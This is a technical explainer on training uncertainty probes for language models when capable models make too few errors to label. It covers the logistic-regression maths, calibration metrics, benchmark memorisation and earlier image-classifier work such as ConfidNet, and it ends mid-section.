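# Training uncertainty probes for language models when there are no wrong answers to learn from

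## Uncertainty probes and the labels they learn from

An uncertainty probe is a small classifier that estimates the probability that a language model's answer is right, using numbers the model computes while producing that answer. A hospital could use this probability to decide which answers to accept and which to pass to a doctor. Asking the model to state its confidence takes less work but gives poor estimates. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) prompted open models from the LLaMA and Mistral families for their confidence and found that the stated figures matched the real error rate poorly, and no better in the more accurate models. They got better estimates by training on graded answers, some right and some wrong. Such training needs wrong answers, and capable models now produce few of them on the questions available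 to researchers.

### From hidden state to probability

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, describes the computation as a running sum. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block adds two updates to the vector: one from its attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and one from a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. After the last block, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. The hidden state is the vector at a given token position after a given block. It usually has a few thousand entries, and a single entry seldom means anything.

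A linear probe holds one weight for each entry. It multiplies the hidden state $h$ by the weights $w$, adds up the products together with a constant $b$, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88 and a total of −2 gives 0.12. The vector $w$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, and confidence rises as the state moves along it. The language model stays frozen, so adding a probe doesn't change its answers.

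A probe with one linear layer is often enough. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared linear probes with small neural networks on three models of seven to eight billion parameters and four datasets, and the two performed almost identically at every layer. Kapoor and colleagues found that a probe on frozen hidden states did well on multiple-choice questions, but for questions with free-text answers they also had to adjust the language model's weights. Their probe was already a small neural network, so a more elaborate classifier would probably not have closed the gap.

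### The usual recipe

Researchers ask the model a set of questions and record its answers. They grade multiple-choice answers against an answer key and free-text answers with a second language model. Each question gets a label $y$, which is 1 for a right answer (a positive example) and 0 for a wrong one (a negative example). Some probes, such as P(IK), an early one from 2022, instead use the share of right answers over repeated samples. The researchers also store the hidden state for each answer, and fit $w$ and $b$ to predict the labels from these states. This requires only a modest amount of data. Kapoor and colleagues drew about 20,000 examples from 16 benchmarks, and found that a thousand were enough to beat methods without training, at least when they also adjusted the model's weights.

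The fitting step minimises the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the training questions:

$$L = -\big[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

A positive example adds $-\log p$ to the loss, which pushes the confidence up. A negative example adds $-\log(1-p)$, which pushes it down. If nothing in the training penalises the constant $b$, these pushes balance when the average confidence over the training set equals the share of right answers in it. With a model that gets 97% of the questions right, the probe's confidence averages 0.97, and the probe can learn when to go lower from only 3% of the examples. With a model that gets everything right, there is no point of balance because raising $b$ always reduces the loss. A probe that gives nearly 1 to every question, whatever the hidden state, is then as good as any other. This is why Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty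 in Language Models*, insist that some of the labels must be negative.

The recipe does not specify which hidden state to store. Trial and error is enough to choose the layer. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces knowledge from training data to model behaviour, fits one logistic regression per layer and keeps the layer whose regression does best on held-out questions.

The token position at which a probe reads the model's state changes what the probe estimates. A before-answer probe reads the state right after the question and estimates whether the model can answer it. The estimate is the same whatever answer follows. This probe is useful for deciding whether to refuse a question or look something up before generating a reply. An after-answer probe reads the state at the last token of the finished answer and estimates whether that answer is right.

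### Calibration and discrimination

A probe's probabilities can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse. A probe is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the observed share of right answers. For example, four in five of the answers it scores at 0.8 are right. A probe discriminates well if it gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Discrimination depends only on the order of the scores, while calibration depends on their values.

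The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) defines it without the curve, as the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

For calibration, most papers report the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts the $N$ predictions into groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy within each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

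$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\big|$$

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets five right, and two probes score the answers as follows.

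| Questions | Outcome | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | right | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 6 | right | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 7–10 | wrong | 0.2 | 0.8 |

There are 25 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher score in 16 of them, the scores tie in 8, and the wrong answer has the higher score in one (question 6 against question 5). Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (16 + 4)/25 = 0.8. Both probes put the questions in the same order, so they have the same AUROC.

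Their calibration differs sharply. Probe A assigns 0.8 to a group in which four of five answers are right and 0.2 to a group in which one of five is, so its ECE is 0. Probe B's gap between score and accuracy is 0.1 in the first group and 0.6 in the second, which averages to an ECE of 0.35. The Brier scores are 0.16 for probe A and 0.345 for probe B. The difference of 0.185 comes entirely from calibration, since it equals the average of probe B's squared gaps, 0.01 and 0.36. The remaining 0.16 comes from the ranking, which is good but imperfect.

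A low ECE does not show that a probe is useful. A third probe that gave 0.5 to all ten questions would also have an ECE of 0, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and its Brier score 0.25. Liang and colleagues point out that a constant score equal to the model's accuracy is perfectly calibrated but cannot rank right answers above wrong ones. Hager and colleagues use the Brier score as their main measure because it reflects both calibration and ranking.

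Temperature scaling, the standard method for correcting poor calibration after training, would not fix probe B. It divides the total inside the logistic function by a positive constant $T$, which the researcher picks on held-out graded answers; Kapoor and colleagues reserved 2,000 examples for it. Both of probe B's scores are above 0.5, so both totals are positive and stay positive after the division. The confidence on questions 6 to 10 could fall towards 0.5 but never to 0.2. The researcher also needs wrong answers to choose $T$, and these are already in short supply for training.

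A probe's performance can also depend on whether it reads the model before or after the answer. On ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, Hager and colleagues' ordinary probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached an AUROC of 0.596 before the answer and 0.824 after it. For the study's other two models, Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B, the after-answer probe scored about 0.1 higher. Part of what an early reading picks up may just be the difficulty of the question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, which studies models that run the same layers several times, took readings early in the reasoning. After controlling for question difficulty, the hidden states added little across questions, though they still helped separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

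The gain over simpler signals is also modest. Liang and colleagues predicted whether answers were correct from growing sets of features. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, features built from the meanings of repeated answers gave an AUROC of 0.871. Adding token probabilities raised it to 0.884, and adding hidden states raised it to 0.908. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, both additions together raised it from 0.796 to 0.807. Hidden states helped most with the model's confident errors, which users are least likely to catch.

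### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

The label 0 records that an answer was wrong, but not why. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge that more training could fill. For example, a small model's training data may have included nothing about the melting point of an obscure compound, and training on more chemistry texts would fill that gap. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question itself, so more training won't reduce it. Hager and colleagues give the example of asking a model whether a coin that the user has just flipped landed on heads or tails.

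With a fixed set-up, there is a formula that separates the two. Liang and colleagues give it in terms of entropy $H$, a measure of how widely the probability spreads over possible answers $y$ to a question $x$:

$$H[y \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\big[H[y \mid x, \theta]\big] + I[y; \theta \mid x]$$

The first term, the aleatoric part, is the average spread that remains when the model's weights $\theta$ are fixed. The second, the epistemic part, is the information that the weights carry about the answer, and it is large when different plausible weights would lead to different answers. Computing it requires a probability distribution over the weights, which can only be roughly approximated for a large language model. The boundary between the two parts also depends on the set-up, since the uncertainty becomes epistemic if the model is given a film of the coin landing. For such reasons, several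 surveys that Liang and colleagues review question whether the classical division suits language models.

Larger models have less epistemic uncertainty, as Hager and colleagues point out, but a coin toss remains just as unpredictable. As models improve, the negative examples caused by a lack of knowledge or skill therefore run out, and these are the errors that a probe most needs to recognise.

### How the negative examples disappear

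A dataset can lack negative examples because its questions are too easy. The model can correctly answer almost every question in such a saturated dataset, and would also get new questions of the same kind right, so the labels are a fair guide to those questions. The probe's high confidence is misplaced only on harder questions, as Hager and colleagues found when they tested such probes on graduate-level science.

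Memorisation is a different problem, because models can memorise hard questions too. GPQA is a set of science questions that experts wrote to be hard for the best models of the day. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) let four public base models (models before any training as assistants) keep writing after they had answered a benchmark question, and counted how many other test questions appeared in the output. A question counted only if its text, options and correct answer all matched and none of this was already in the input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out 34.6% of GPQA's main set, while the other three models wrote out none of it. So one model may have memorised a dataset that is apparently new to another.

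If someone trains a probe for ERNIE on those questions, hidden states that go with graduate-level physics would get the label 1, and the probe could learn to predict that the model answers such physics correctly. On a new physics problem of the same difficulty, the model has no stored answer and may well fail, but the probe would still predict a correct answer. Memorised questions therefore give the probe misleading evidence about hard problems, rather than leaving them out of its training data as easy questions do.

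It is hard to measure how far success on familiar items overstates success on similar new ones. The same study recomputed each benchmark score with every leaked item marked wrong, and ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55. This drop may overstate the effect of leakage, since the model might have solved some of those items unaided. Testing models on altered tasks is a more direct measure. On 89 coding tasks with changed requirements or starting code, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* interprets these drops as signs of overfitting to the benchmark but does not claim that they prove a leak. The changes may also have made some tasks harder.

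A researcher also cannot easily tell which problem a dataset has. A search for copied text misses the cases that *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) classes as derivative, where the question is new but the material behind it was in the training data. Practice on similar problems makes the distinction even less clear. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a model that has seen 10,000 school mathematics problems of one type. It may solve the next by completing a familiar pattern, whereas a model that had seen three would have to reason. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), training on just one copy of the test set of MATH, a mathematics benchmark, lowered the error below the minimum that the fitted curves implied for unlimited computation on clean data. The models had at most 344 million parameters, so the size of the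 effect may not carry over to large ones.

The obvious remedy is to write new, harder questions, but this is expensive and the questions may not stay hard for long. Hager and colleagues put the cost of GPQA at around $120,000. They also note that the best models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, rose from under 10% to over 60% within a year of its release. New questions may also end up in the next model's training data.

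Some recipes already include a stopgap. When the model has produced no wrong answer to a question, *LUMOS* picks one of the wrong options at random, places it after the question and labels the resulting hidden state 0. The model did not make this mistake itself, so a probe trained on such states may or may not recognise the model's real errors. Anyone training a probe for a model that makes no mistakes must first decide where the labels will come from.

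## A probe trained on questions the model gets right

Without negative examples, nothing in training limits a probe's confidence. Logistic regression is simple enough to show exactly what happens in that case, and a 2026 experiment shows how much of the problem remains when the training set includes a few wrong answers.

### When every label is 1

If every label is 1, half of the cross-entropy loss disappears and each question contributes only $-\log p$. The slope of the average loss with respect to the constant $b$, usually called the bias, is

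$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)$$

Every $p_i$ is below 1, so the slope is negative whatever the value of $b$. Gradient descent changes $b$ in small steps against the slope, so every step raises $b$.

The steps shrink as the confidence nears 1, but they never reach zero. For example, a probe that has only a bias, starts at a confidence of 0.5 and learns with a step size of 1 reaches a confidence of about 0.99 after 100 steps, 0.999 after 1,000 and 0.9999 after 10,000.

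The weights grow as well. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when a linear classifier can sort a training set without a mistake, no finite weights minimize the loss. Gradient descent drives the loss to zero while the weights grow without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. This applies to any training set with only one label, because a positive bias alone sorts it correctly.

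They also worked out the direction in which the weights grow. If all labels are 1, their result implies that the probe's total $w \cdot h + b$ becomes proportional to $m \cdot h + 1$, where $m$ is the point closest to zero among all weighted averages of the training states. The probe then measures how much a new hidden state shares what the training states have in common, not whether the answer is right. Hidden states from a hard question in the same prompt format probably share most of it too, so they also get a confidence near 1.

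Real training runs stop early. Hager and colleagues trained for 375 steps (three passes through 1,000 questions in batches of eight) with a learning rate of 0.0005. Plain gradient descent could raise the bias by at most 0.19 in that time, so most of the rise in confidence would have to come from the combined effect of small changes to thousands of weights.

A penalty on large values also stops the growth, but the final confidence then depends on the size of the penalty, not on how often the model errs. Adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}b^2$ to the loss of the bias-only probe gives a final confidence of 0.97 for $\lambda = 0.01$ and 0.84 for $\lambda = 0.1$. The logistic regression in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, stops with an error message if all the labels are the same, which is better than returning a probe that only appears to work.

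### How a constant scores

The scores of a probe that always gives the same confidence are easy to calculate, which makes them a useful yardstick. Suppose the model's accuracy on a test set is $a$ and the probe gives every answer the confidence $c$. All predictions fall into one group, so

$$\mathrm{ECE} = |c-a|, \qquad \mathrm{Brier} = (c-a)^2 + a(1-a)$$

For $c = 1$, both equal $1-a$, the share of wrong answers. Any constant confidence has an AUROC of 0.5. A probe with an AUROC near 0.5 and a Brier score near $1-a$ has learned little except to output high confidence.

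The best constant is $c = a$, with a Brier score of $a(1-a)$. Anyone who knows the model's accuracy on the test questions can achieve this score without looking inside the model. This standard is harder to meet than it seems, because a researcher usually doesn't know the accuracy on new questions in advance.

### An experiment with easy training questions

Hager and colleagues wanted to use small open models to imitate the situation of someone training a probe for a much stronger model. They assumed that the researcher has plenty of easy questions, which the model answers correctly and confidently, but no questions that the model would get wrong and whose answers are known. They also assumed that, in use, the model may be asked an unknown number of hard questions.

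The training set drew on 500 questions from SciQ, a multiple-choice science dataset, and 500 from CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. It included only questions that a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, had answered correctly. The probes were for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-3-12B and Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters. Each model wrote brief reasoning before its final answer, so an after-answer probe could draw on both the reasoning and the answer.

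The two hard test sets were GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, and the easy one was ARC-Easy. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level science questions, chosen from GPQA because the annotators agreed on them. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with more answer options, and Hager and colleagues used its STEM and health questions.

All three models made some errors on the training set but scored above 90%, which left fewer than 100 negative examples for each probe. Hager and colleagues kept these errors deliberately, because a probe trained on a single label would have been too easy to beat. The base probes, which they trained on these answers from the unmodified models, are therefore stronger than probes trained only on correct answers would be.

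The table gives their results, with the score of a constant 1 for comparison.

| Test set | Model | Accuracy | Brier, constant 1 | Brier, before answer | Brier, after answer | AUROC, before | AUROC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Llama-8B | 0.247 | 0.753 | 0.719 | 0.494 | 0.550 | 0.685 |
| GPQA | Phi-4 | 0.551 | 0.449 | 0.312 | 0.396 | 0.502 | 0.591 |
| GPQA | Gemma-12B | 0.323 | 0.677 | 0.663 | 0.598 | 0.466 | 0.486 |
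| MMLU-Pro | Llama-8B | 0.366 | 0.634 | 0.552 | 0.423 | 0.558 | 0.741 |
| MMLU-Pro | Phi-4 | 0.680 | 0.320 | 0.219 | 0.265 | 0.636 | 0.683 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma-12B | 0.526 | 0.474 | 0.453 | 0.387 | 0.467 | 0.732 |
| ARC-Easy | Llama-8B | 0.929 | 0.071 | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.596 | 0.824 |
| ARC-Easy | Phi-4 | 0.979 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.739 | 0.838 |
| ARC-Easy | Gemma-12B | 0.971 | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.673 | 0.771 |

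The before-answer probe for Llama-8B did worst. On GPQA its Brier score was 0.719 and its ECE was 0.728. Always predicting 1 would have scored 0.753 on both, because Llama-8B got only 24.7% of the questions right, about what guessing among four options would achieve. If the probe was overconfident at every level of confidence, as seems likely with such a large ECE, its average confidence was about 0.975.

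On ARC-Easy, the same probe had a Brier score of 0.070, barely better than the 0.071 from always predicting 1. A researcher who tested only on easy questions would see a low Brier score and a low ECE of 0.066, and only the low AUROC would give some warning that the probe was nearly useless on GPQA. AUROC doesn't always give that warning. Llama-8B's after-answer probe ranked answers well on ARC-Easy but was still badly overconfident on GPQA, with an ECE of 0.551.

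Hager and colleagues point to Phi-4 as evidence that probes trained on easy data fail on hard data. Its Brier scores rose from 0.219 and 0.265 on MMLU-Pro to 0.312 and 0.396 on GPQA. But Phi-4 was also less accurate on GPQA, and that alone would raise the Brier score of a constant prediction of 1 by 0.129, about as much as the larger of the two increases. A comparison with the best constant prediction is more convincing, because none of the twelve base-probe results on the hard sets beats its score of $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the model's accuracy on that set. The closest is Phi-4's before-answer probe on MMLU-Pro, at 0.219 against 0.218.

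### Wrong average confidence and weak ranking

Lowering the bias corrects an average confidence that is too high, but it can't improve a weak ranking, because it lowers every total by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.

The Brier score splits accordingly. With $\bar{p}$ for the average confidence,

$$\mathrm{Brier} = (\bar{p}-a)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p-y)$$

The first term is the error due to the wrong average. Subtracting the average error from every score would leave only the second term, and lowering the bias would have nearly the same effect. Hager and colleagues don't report $\bar{p}$, but a probe that is overconfident at every level has an ECE equal to $\bar{p}-a$.

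On that assumption, Llama-8B's after-answer probe on MMLU-Pro suffers mainly from a wrong average. Of its Brier score of 0.423, 0.207 comes from the wrong average and 0.216 from the rest. Shifting its predictions to correct the average would therefore make it better than the best constant, which would score 0.232. The probe also ranks fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.741. Gemma's before-answer probe on the same questions has a wrong average and also ranks poorly, with an AUROC of 0.467. Its Brier score of 0.453 splits into 0.201 and 0.252, so a shift would only make it about as good as the best constant, which would score 0.249. Gemma's after-answer probe reached an AUROC of 0.732, so the model's hidden states did contain useful information once it had answered.

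The GPQA figures are less reliable. With 198 questions, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.04 to 0.05, so Gemma's 0.466 and 0.486 are compatible with chance. Llama-8B's low before-answer figure may come from the model guessing rather than from a weak probe. If a model guesses on every question, even a perfect probe could not predict beforehand which answers will be right.

Shifting scores by a constant can raise accuracy a lot when the scores rank the answers well. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found the same fault in a model's own answers. They asked Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from its premises. It answered yes every time, although only half of the conclusions did. Yet the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.89, and adding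 one constant to that difference raised the accuracy from 50% to 81%. A constant can do little on another of their tasks, which required following long paths through a maze, because the score difference had an AUROC of 0.54. A probe reached only 0.58 on that task.

A simple correction may not be enough, even when a probe ranks answers well. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes that ranked correct medical statements above incorrect ones but had an average ECE of 0.341. Platt scaling, which fits a new bias and a common factor for all the weights, reduced this to 0.135. ECE stayed above 0.05, a common limit for good calibration, after scaling in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and writing style.

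Villuri and colleagues fitted their constant on labelled examples, but they did about as well by setting the threshold at the median score. This works without individual labels if one knows that half of the conclusions are valid. Similarly, a researcher who knew the model's accuracy on the new questions could lower a probe's bias until its average confidence matched that accuracy. Hager and colleagues assume that nobody knows how many hard questions will come, so this method can't be used in their setting.

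Some of the weak ranking would probably remain even with plenty of errors to learn from. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, trained probes on seven datasets where the models made enough mistakes. Linear probes on the last token's hidden state averaged an AUROC of 0.82 on new questions from the training dataset. For Qwen-3-8B, the AUROC was 0.79 on other datasets with the same type of task and 0.60 on different types. Hager and colleagues' main comparison includes no probe trained on hard questions, so we can't tell from it how much of the poor ranking comes from missing errors and how much from the change of dataset. They found that dropout and unlearning, two ways of making the model err on easy questions, improved the Brier score in most settings, mainly through better calibration. Missing errors therefore probably explain much of the error in the probe's average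 confidence.

### Why reweighting needs at least one error

Suppose a model gets 970 of 1,000 training questions right, and the probe starts by giving every answer a confidence of 0.5. Each right answer pushes the probe's weights towards its hidden state, and each wrong answer pushes them away from its own with equal strength. Because there are far more right answers, the first step mostly moves the weights towards what all the hidden states have in common. The standard remedies for rare labels are class weights, which make each rare example count for more in the loss, and oversampling, which repeats the rare examples.

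Balanced class weights give the 30 errors the same total influence as the 970 right answers. The first step then follows

$$\mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}$$

where each $\mu$ is the average hidden state of its group. Whatever the groups share cancels out, and the probe starts learning how they differ. Repeating each error about 32 times has nearly the same effect.

This advantage is greatest in short training runs. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) found that class weights strongly affected neural networks early in training, but that the effect faded with longer training unless something like a penalty on large network weights preserved it. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) explains part of this for linear models. Class weights affect how fast a linear classifier learns when it can separate the labels perfectly,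 and they determine the bias when it can't.

A probe is likely to separate its training examples perfectly. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate*, proved for normally distributed inputs that logistic regression has no finite solution when there are too many input variables per example, even if both labels are present. A hidden state has a few thousand entries, and Hager and colleagues had 1,000 training questions. Their short training runs therefore kept the weights from growing much further.

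Class weights also distort the probabilities. If the model is right 97% of the time, a probe fitted with balanced weights would give a confidence of about 0.5. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues found the same distortion in medical prediction in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022). According to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of such methods, their resampled models strongly overestimated the probability of the rarer outcome and had no higher AUROC than uncorrected ones. For a probe, the rarer outcome is a wrong answer, so the probe's confidence would be too low. In the simple case, adding $\log(970/30) \approx 3.5$ to the bias undoes the shift. But the review cites simulations in which recalibrating afterwards did not always repair the damage.

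None of these methods works without wrong answers. Oversampling has no wrong answers to repeat, and $\mu_{\text{wrong}}$ is undefined. The formula for balanced weights in diffprivlib's *Source code for sklearn.linear_model._logistic* divides by the number of examples with each label, so it would divide by zero. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) trained a probe on the intermediate answers of reasoning models and instead multiplied the loss on right answers by the ratio of wrong answers to right ones. With no wrong answers, this ratio is 0, so the whole loss is 0 and the probe stays at its random starting values.

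If a model gets some questions wrong, the number of errors matters more than their share. Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, calls 20 rare cases in a sample of 1,000 a problem but considers 2,000 in 100,000 ample, although both are 2%. Recalibrating a probe also requires examples of the rarer label. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) trained a class-weighted probe to detect conflicts in what models had learned about facts that change over time. For one model, the study had only 19 examples of the rarer label for calibration, and the resulting probabilities were so unstable that it reported them only descriptively.

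If a model gets 98% of easy questions right, a researcher can therefore collect more easy questions until there are enough errors, although all the errors will be on easy questions. This doesn't work with memorised data, because a model that can reproduce every answer makes no errors however large the dataset is.

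## Image classifiers that had memorised their training data

Researchers encountered this problem in image classifiers years before it arose in language models. An image classifier trains on the same labelled pictures many times, so by the end it gets nearly all of them right, including many it would have got wrong if they had been new to it. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The network classified 95.56% of its training images correctly, but only 65.96% of images it had not trained on.

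The researchers wanted to train a second model to predict the classifier's errors. They could train it on the classifier's own training images, which contained few errors to learn from, or hold some images back, which would leave the classifier with less training data. Their main solution was to change the label that the second model learned to predict.

### A graded label for every image

A classifier with $K$ categories gives each one a probability and predicts the category with the highest. That highest probability is the obvious confidence score, but it tends to be high for wrong predictions too. Corbière and colleagues propose the true class probability, or TCP, which is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct category $y^*$:

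$$\mathrm{TCP}(x, y^*) = P(Y = y^* \mid w, x)$$

Here $x$ is the image and $w$ is the classifier's weights. Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.6 to cat, 0.3 to dog and 0.1 to fox. The highest probability is 0.6 whatever the image shows, but the TCP is 0.6 if it shows a cat and 0.3 if it shows a dog.

If the TCP is above 1/2, the prediction must be right, because the other categories share less than 1/2. If it is below $1/K$, the prediction must be wrong, because the highest of $K$ probabilities that add up to 1 is at least $1/K$. Between these limits, the prediction may be right or wrong. With probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, for example, a right prediction has a TCP of 0.45 and a wrong one may have 0.40. Corbière and colleagues found very little such overlap on CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten categories, possibly because modern networks tend to give extreme probabilities.

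Nobody can compute the TCP of a new image, since that requires the correct category. A small network called ConfidNet therefore learns to predict it. ConfidNet is essentially a probe with five layers. It reads the activations in the classifier's second-to-last layer and gives a confidence $\hat{c}$ between 0 and 1, while the classifier stays frozen. Training minimises the squared difference from the TCP over $N$ images:

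$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\hat{c}(x_i) - \mathrm{TCP}(x_i, y_i^*)\big)^2$$

In a second stage, ConfidNet gets its own copy of the classifier's earlier layers and adjusts that too, which leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged.

With ordinary labels, a correct prediction is labelled 1 whether its probability was 0.51 or 0.99. Those two predictions have different TCPs, so TCP labels vary even in a dataset with no errors. Training on TCPs also stops the probe's bias from rising forever. If the probe had only a bias, its confidence would settle at the average TCP.

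Corbière and colleagues' main measure is AUPR-Error, the area under the precision-recall curve when errors are the class to detect. Each point on the curve comes from flagging every prediction below some confidence threshold. Precision is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, and recall is the share of all errors that are flagged. A confidence ranking that puts every error below every correct prediction scores 100%, and a random ranking scores roughly the percentage of errors in the test set.

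On CIFAR-10, ConfidNet scored 49.94 with the graded target and 47.95 with right/wrong labels and the cross-entropy loss. The classifier's highest probability scored 45.36. The two versions of ConfidNet differ in both label and loss, so the grading may not account for all of the gain. On SVHN, a set of house-number images, the gap between the two versions was only 0.72 points. That is less than the variation between training runs reported in *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the work.

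Another variant divides the TCP by the highest probability, so every right prediction gets the label 1 and only the wrong ones get graded labels. On CIFAR-10 this scored 48.78, between the other two. On CamVid, a set of road scenes in which every pixel is an example, it scored 51.35, compared with 50.51 for the plain TCP. Grading right answers may therefore help most when errors are scarce, but one result in each direction is weak evidence.

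### Training images or held-out images

Corbière and colleagues also tried training ConfidNet on a held-out tenth of the data instead of the classifier's own training images. The table gives the AUPR-Error from the 2019 paper and the averages over five runs from the 2020 paper. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

| Dataset and classifier | 2019, training images | 2019, held-out | 2020, training images | 2020, held-out |
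|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 57.34 | 33.41 | 59.72 | 38.22 |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 43.94 | 34.22 | 45.45 | 31.90 |
| SVHN | 50.72 | 47.96 | 48.64 | 43.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.94 | 48.93 | 53.72 | 53.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.68 | 73.85 | 73.55 | 73.82 |

Training ConfidNet on held-out images worked much worse on MNIST and made almost no difference on CIFAR-100. The number of errors explains most of this. If CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images were split 90 to 10, the classifier would get 4.44% of 45,000 training images wrong, or about 2,000, and 34.04% of 5,000 held-out images, or about 1,700. ConfidNet would therefore have nearly as many errors to learn from in the held-out images as in the training images.

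On MNIST, accuracy was above 97% on both the training and held-out parts. A held-out tenth of the 60,000 images would therefore contain fewer than 180 errors. At the same error rate, the training part would contain nine times as many. Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021) later reused two of these classifiers and reported their test accuracies in *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*. At those accuracies, the small convolutional network would make about 54 errors on the held-out MNIST images, and the CIFAR-10 network would make about 390 on its held-out images.

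The held-out sets also contain fewer images, and so fewer graded labels. This can't be the main reason the score fell on MNIST, because CIFAR-100 had the same proportional reduction in images and its score didn't fall.

Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, recommend the opposite of what worked on MNIST. DEUP, short for direct epistemic uncertainty prediction, trains a second model $e(x)$ to predict how large the main model's loss will be on an input $x$. It then subtracts an estimate $a(x)$ of the aleatoric uncertainty:

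$$u(x) = e(x) - a(x)$$

The remainder $u(x)$ estimates the epistemic uncertainty. If no estimate of $a(x)$ is available, Lahlou and colleagues set it to zero and accept that $u(x)$ will be too high.

For a classifier, the loss is usually $-\log \mathrm{TCP}$, so DEUP's labels carry the same information as ConfidNet's on a different scale. The two methods differ in which examples they use. Lahlou and colleagues train $e(x)$ on the main model's errors on examples outside its training data. They argue that errors on the training data are unusually small, so a predictor trained on them would generally underestimate the uncertainty elsewhere. On CIFAR-100, such a predictor would be trained on images with an error rate of 4.4% and then applied to new ones with an error rate of 34%.

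The two findings conflict only when an accurate classifier makes too few errors on held-out data, and even then the choice of training data depends on the purpose. Corbière and colleagues judged ConfidNet by measures that depend only on ranking, and estimates of the error rate that are eight times too low can still rank images well. DEUP needs estimates of the right size because it subtracts another quantity from them. Training on the training images of a dataset like MNIST is therefore reasonable for someone who only wants to send the most doubtful cases to a human, but calibrated probabilities require held-out errors, at least to correct the confidence afterwards.

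Lahlou and colleagues describe a way to get out-of-sample errors without a separate held-out set. They split the training data into several parts, train a new model on all but one, and record its errors on the part left out. They repeat this with new random splits to collect errors from the whole dataset. The method requires training many models, and each learns from less data than the final one, so the recorded errors are not exactly those of the final model.

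They also relax their rule to allow errors on training data to be included with the others, as a sign that uncertainty is low at those points. One of the inputs they tried for the second model marks whether an example was in the main model's training data.

### Predictors that accepted almost every error

Luo and colleagues tested these ideas on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. They used two trained classifiers. ViT, a vision transformer, correctly classified 83.90% of the 50,000 validation images, and ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, correctly classified 68.72%. The error predictor was a full copy of one of these networks with a single output, trained for one pass through the classifier's training images.

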